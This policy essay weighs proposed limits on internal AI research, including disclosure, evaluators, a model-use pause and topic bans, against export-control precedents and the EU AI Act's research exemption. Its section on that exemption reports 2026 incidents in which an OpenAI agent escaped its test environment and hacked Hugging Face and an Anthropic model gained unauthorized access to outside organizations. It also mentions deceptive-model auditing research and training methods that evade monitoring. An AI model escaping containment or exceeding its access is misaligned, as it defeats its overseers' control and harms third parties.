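The current dispute is mostly about a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the field as a whole. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

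Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei had written pages on making AI behave and nothing on making officials behave. He also thought that regulating the few laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep others out. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) likewise argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors.

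The record on export controls supports part of Le Pogam's argument. Relative to their foreign sales, small space suppliers bore far higher compliance costs than large ones, but both had to follow the same rules. If a law covered only the largest AI developers, as Le Pogam expects, start-ups would not have to comply. His worry about unchecked officials has better support, since the Commerce Department imposed the June 2026 order by private letter and without interagency review.

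Critics of the June order, such as the former Commerce official William Reinsch and OpenAI's Jason Kwon, came closer to making the argument from export controls. But they were responding to restrictions on foreigners' access, so their points apply much less to a rule that treats all researchers alike.

Advocates of a research ban also cite the deemed-export rule, but as an example to follow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list it among existing American laws that a country might use to contain dangerous AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI far more capable than humans an extinction risk. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that limits on chips alone would fail. By their figures, the computation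 needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so developers could get around a ban on large training runs unless it also slowed the research behind that trend.

The deemed-export rule is an odd model for controls on internal AI research. It limits who may learn a technology but lets an American team develop anything it likes. It also exempts research meant for publication, whereas the draft treaty would forbid publishing prohibited work. The wartime secrecy orders on patents are a closer precedent, and the treaty cites their peacetime successor, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The wartime orders had a large measured effect on where companies patented afterwards.

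### What the rules drove away, and why

Some of the losses were real, such as the declined Egyptian contract, an MIT group's withdrawal from a space mission, and Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from the Tokyo hacking contest. They show that a badly designed control on AI research could lead people to give up useful projects. But nobody knows how many projects were lost, so these cases do not show that a particular control would do more harm than good.

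The cases say more about causes than about size. Four features of the rules seem to have mattered:

- **Permission for each person.** An employer had to apply for a named individual, so the easiest way to avoid the rule was to choose somebody else. BIS thought this effect serious enough to exempt quantum researchers from it.
- **An edge that depends on content.** People had to know whether a drawing, a bug report or a machine's manual was on a list before they could safely share it. Hewlett-Packard ran its contest in Canada, where the rules were clearer, in the same year that it withdrew from Japan.
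- **Waiting with no certain end.** Few companies faced a refusal, but a summer intern or a live contest could not wait two months.
- **Severe penalties for a wrong guess.** These mattered mainly in combination with an unclear edge. Anthropic's shutdown for its American customers in June 2026 is the clearest example.

The evidence is uneven on how much unclear rules, penalties and broad rules each chilled research. The Tokyo contest comes close to a natural experiment on unclear rules, since the same company faced two versions of one control within a year. The effect of penalties alone is much less certain, because at least some universities kept taking restricted contracts after Roth went to prison. The breadth of a rule may also have mattered less than people feared, as some companies were already running their laboratories under the stricter reading of "use" that alarmed universities.

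### Five proposed controls

A rule that limits a model to citizens needs no analogy, because it is an export control. The June 2026 order was one, and the objection applies to it in full. The other main proposals differ:

| Control | Permission for each person? | Does work wait? | Does the edge depend on the content of the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the risks of internal use | No | No | Hardly |
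| Evaluators inside the company | No | No | No |
| A 60–90 day wait before a new model helps build the next | No | Yes, for one use of one model | Partly |
| Government power to block a model or its training | No | Yes, if officials use it | Depends on the test |
| A ban on research topics | No | Prohibited work stops entirely | Yes |

None of the five requires a license for each researcher, the feature that officials themselves came to regard as most harmful.

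**Disclosure.** California's 2025 law on advanced AI, *SB 53*, already has a rule of this kind. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The developer must also publish a safety framework that covers internal use, but may redact trade secrets and details whose release would harm cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

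A researcher at such a company can start an experiment the same afternoon. The law could still discourage useful work in one way. Companies must report the assessments they carry out, so a nervous manager might commission fewer of them or write them blandly. The requirement to assess internal use limits how far companies can cut back on assessments, but it doesn't prevent bland ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one framework for the California law and keeping another for its real decisions. If he is right, disclosure places little burden on companies partly because it has little effect on what they do.

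According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants outside evaluators to have lasting, employee-like access to each leading company. They would check whether the company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. An older Anthropic proposal, described by The Decoder, would require at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. It would also require a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking a lenient evaluator.

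The nearest equivalent in export law is the technology control plan, which records who sees what and lets the work continue. Evaluators might make researchers self-conscious about odd-looking experiments, such as training a model to deceive so that others can practice catching it, but there is no evidence yet on whether they do. The difficulty so far has been that companies limit evaluators' access. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

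Nationality rules can also obstruct this kind of oversight. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model after the company first proposed it in May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides were already arguing over the scope of access when the US restrictions complicated the talks. A government that wants outside experts to test models has a reason not to treat all access by foreign experts as an export.

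Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment as covering research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker.

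The wait applies to a model, so Chinese and American engineers lose access to it on the same day, and both can keep using the previous one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They attribute the small effect to research continuing on a model that is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's pacing proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he has said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström calls the 14-day version inadequate. Both criticisms are that the wait would do too little, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it would drive research away.

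Two details of Amodei's proposal could bring back the problems of licensing. A qualified agency could extend the wait, so a company might not know when it would end. The exemption for safety research also depends on a project's purpose, and many projects have more than one. For example, a method for finding a model's hidden mistakes may make the next model both safer and more capable. A cautious team might avoid using the new model for such work, which would chill the research that the wait is supposed to give time for. Security researchers had the same problem with tools that both attackers and defenders use, and the Wassenaar members eased it by explicitly exempting certain activities. A law could likewise exempt activities such as testing safeguards, monitoring models and studying their internal workings.

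Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, as well as testing, with the government authorized to block models it considers unsafe. If officials could act on the pre-training assessment, they could stop a training run before it began.

The precedent is most worrying for a rule that lets officials block a model. The judges who ruled for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objected to broad discretion and to the lack of deadlines and court review, and a blocking power could have all three faults. But it would require far fewer decisions than licensing. BIS handled about 1,000 deemed-export applications a year in the 2000s, while a company trains only a few frontier models, so officials could explain each decision and make it by a fixed date. The rule would be meant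 to stop dangerous models, but it could also lead companies to give up safe ones because they could not predict the decision. Published tests would reduce this chilling effect.

**Topic bans.** The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that could evade monitoring, and advances in AI chips. Medical, robotic and other specialized uses would stay legal if they did not advance general abilities. An international body would decide which restricted topics to monitor and which to prohibit, answer questions about the boundary, and revise it as the field changed. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach, host or publish prohibited work.

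A ban on frontier AI research is meant to stop that research, so the chilling effect is the neighboring work that would stop as well. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher et al. (2026) guess that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, a figure they call speculative. They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible but accept that the ban might have to be somewhat broad within AI.

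The export cases suggest that a ban on AI research would have more spillover than its proponents expect. A scientist who wants a medical model to learn from less data may also discover how to train general models more cheaply, and may not know this until the experiment is over. The ban would also have to reach small laboratories, which have the fewest lawyers. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide, which a university group can afford. An official body that answers questions quickly would help, but when BIS handled questions about export classifications, it took an average of 201 days to answer.

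A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI rather than particular research topics, which in principle leaves ordinary research alone. Researchers would still need to know how close an experiment could come to the forbidden result, and it is hard to measure beforehand whether an AI will be, as Casar puts it, "too powerful for humans to control."

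### The EU's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts research whether or not it is meant for publication. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

The dispute is over how much of an AI company's internal work these provisions cover. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads them narrowly. On this reading, a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it, so the exemption for earlier testing ends then, even if the public never gets access. The exemption for scientific research does not apply if the system has any other purpose, and the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

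If a company trains a small model with a hidden goal solely to see whether auditors can find it, that looks like scientific research, and the model would be exempt. Using another system to make the company's chips train models more efficiently is closer to product research, and the Act could apply. A general assistant used for both kinds of research has more than one purpose, so the scientific exemption would not cover it. Most of the models that AI companies use internally are probably of this kind.

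The text can also be read differently. Its preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo also acknowledges that the boundary between science and product development is blurred. EU chemicals law uses scale and purpose to draw a similar line, but scientific work can be very large, as with a particle accelerator, and a theoretical finding about learning may become the basis of next year's model.

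The question became practical in 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The EU's AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as retold in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Lawyers replied that the research exemption covers such testing.

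The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four EU lawmakers, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that current rules do not apply to research and testing and leave Europeans unprotected. The Act's exemption for early testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which may help the Commission. But OpenAI had intended an isolated test, so the Commission would have to argue that an escape turns an isolated test into a real-world one.

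If the Commission is right, a company can't know in advance whether a test is exempt, because the answer depends on whether the model gets out. This uncertainty is less likely to chill research than the uncertainty in export law, because a company can reduce its risk by containing its tests better, which is what the law is meant to encourage, and it does not have to stop work while officials decide. But the possible fines are large, so some companies might still skip hacking tests they could have run safely.

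The exemption fits secret company research better than the American exclusion does, since it does not require publication. But it may protect too much. Both hacking incidents happened during testing, before the law's main duties clearly applied.

### Why an exclusion for published work fits AI companies badly

The American exclusion suits universities, which want to publish anyway. An AI company that keeps its methods secret would have to change its business to benefit from it.

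The larger problem is that the exclusion rewards publishing a model over restricting access to it. Suppose a company has a model that finds serious flaws in software. If only 50 vetted employees can handle the weights, export rules may apply to each foreign employee among them, but if the company posts the weights online, the rules don't cover those weights and anyone can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights also excluded published weights.

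Export law's exclusion for open research makes sense when the aim is to keep a technology from foreigners who do not yet have it, because controlling something already public achieves nothing. It makes much less sense when the danger lies in what anyone could do with an AI model. A security rule would require the company to limit access, keep dangerous findings secret and screen its staff, but under export law a project that accepts such limits loses the exclusion.

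The incentive to publish is probably weak for the most valuable models. No company would give away weights that were very expensive to train to avoid 200 license applications. The incentive is more plausible for a training method or a set of test results, where a company would lose less by publishing and avoiding the paperwork might matter in a close decision. Some of these would be harmless or useful to share, but others might show how to remove a model's safeguards.

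A better safe harbor would let a company keep its secrets. California's law does this by allowing confidential summaries and redactions. Another option is to exempt named activities, such as reporting a flaw, testing safeguards or giving an evaluator access, whether or not anyone publishes the results. The 2007 advisory committee's idea of a "Trusted Entity" would go further by letting an audited organization decide who could see which information. Each option gives companies a reason to protect dangerous information. The last would favor large companies, which can afford the audits, so it partly supports Le Pogam's complaint.

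### Two hundred licenses, one pause or a report

A rough calculation shows how differently these rules would affect the same laboratory. Assume an AI company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are foreign persons who would need licenses and 600 work on making models more capable. Each license takes 62 days, BIS's average for all applications in 2025. While waiting, a researcher does other work worth half as much to the company. Capability research goes 10% slower with the previous model than with the new one. Under the disclosure rule, five people spend two weeks on each of four reports a year.

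| Rule | Calculation | Research lost, in researcher-days |
|---|---|---|
| License for each foreign researcher's main project | 200 × 62 × 50% | 6,200 |
| License only to use the new model | 200 × 62 × 10% | 1,240 |
| 60-day pause on one use of the new model | 600 × 60 × 10% | 3,600 |
| 90-day pause on one use of the new model | 600 × 90 × 10% | 5,400 |
| Four reports a year | 5 × 14 × 4 | 280 |

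Reporting takes up by far the fewest researcher-days. The gap between licenses and a pause is smaller and depends on the assumptions. If the new model were 17% faster than the old one instead of 10%, a 60-day pause would lose about as many researcher-days as the 200 licenses for main projects. The pause would also be repeated with every frontier model, whereas a deemed-export license has normally lasted about two years. A company with two new models a year would lose 7,200 researcher-days annually to 60-day pauses and about 3,100 to licensing.

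The right figure for the speed-up is uncertain. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But that figure counts all the help from AI, whereas the pause would remove only the newest model's advantage over the one before. Some of the lost time may go to other useful work. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

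A pause could therefore delay more research than licensing and still chill less. Legislators chose the slowdown, and everyone on the project shares it and knows when it will end, unless an agency can extend it. Under licensing, the whole delay falls on the same 200 people, some of whom may wait longer than average or be refused. If the government refused all 200, the company would lose 36,500 researcher-days a year, about ten times as many as in one 60-day pause. These totals leave out foreign researchers who take a job in another country because they do not want to depend on a license, a reason to leave that the pause and the reports do not give them.
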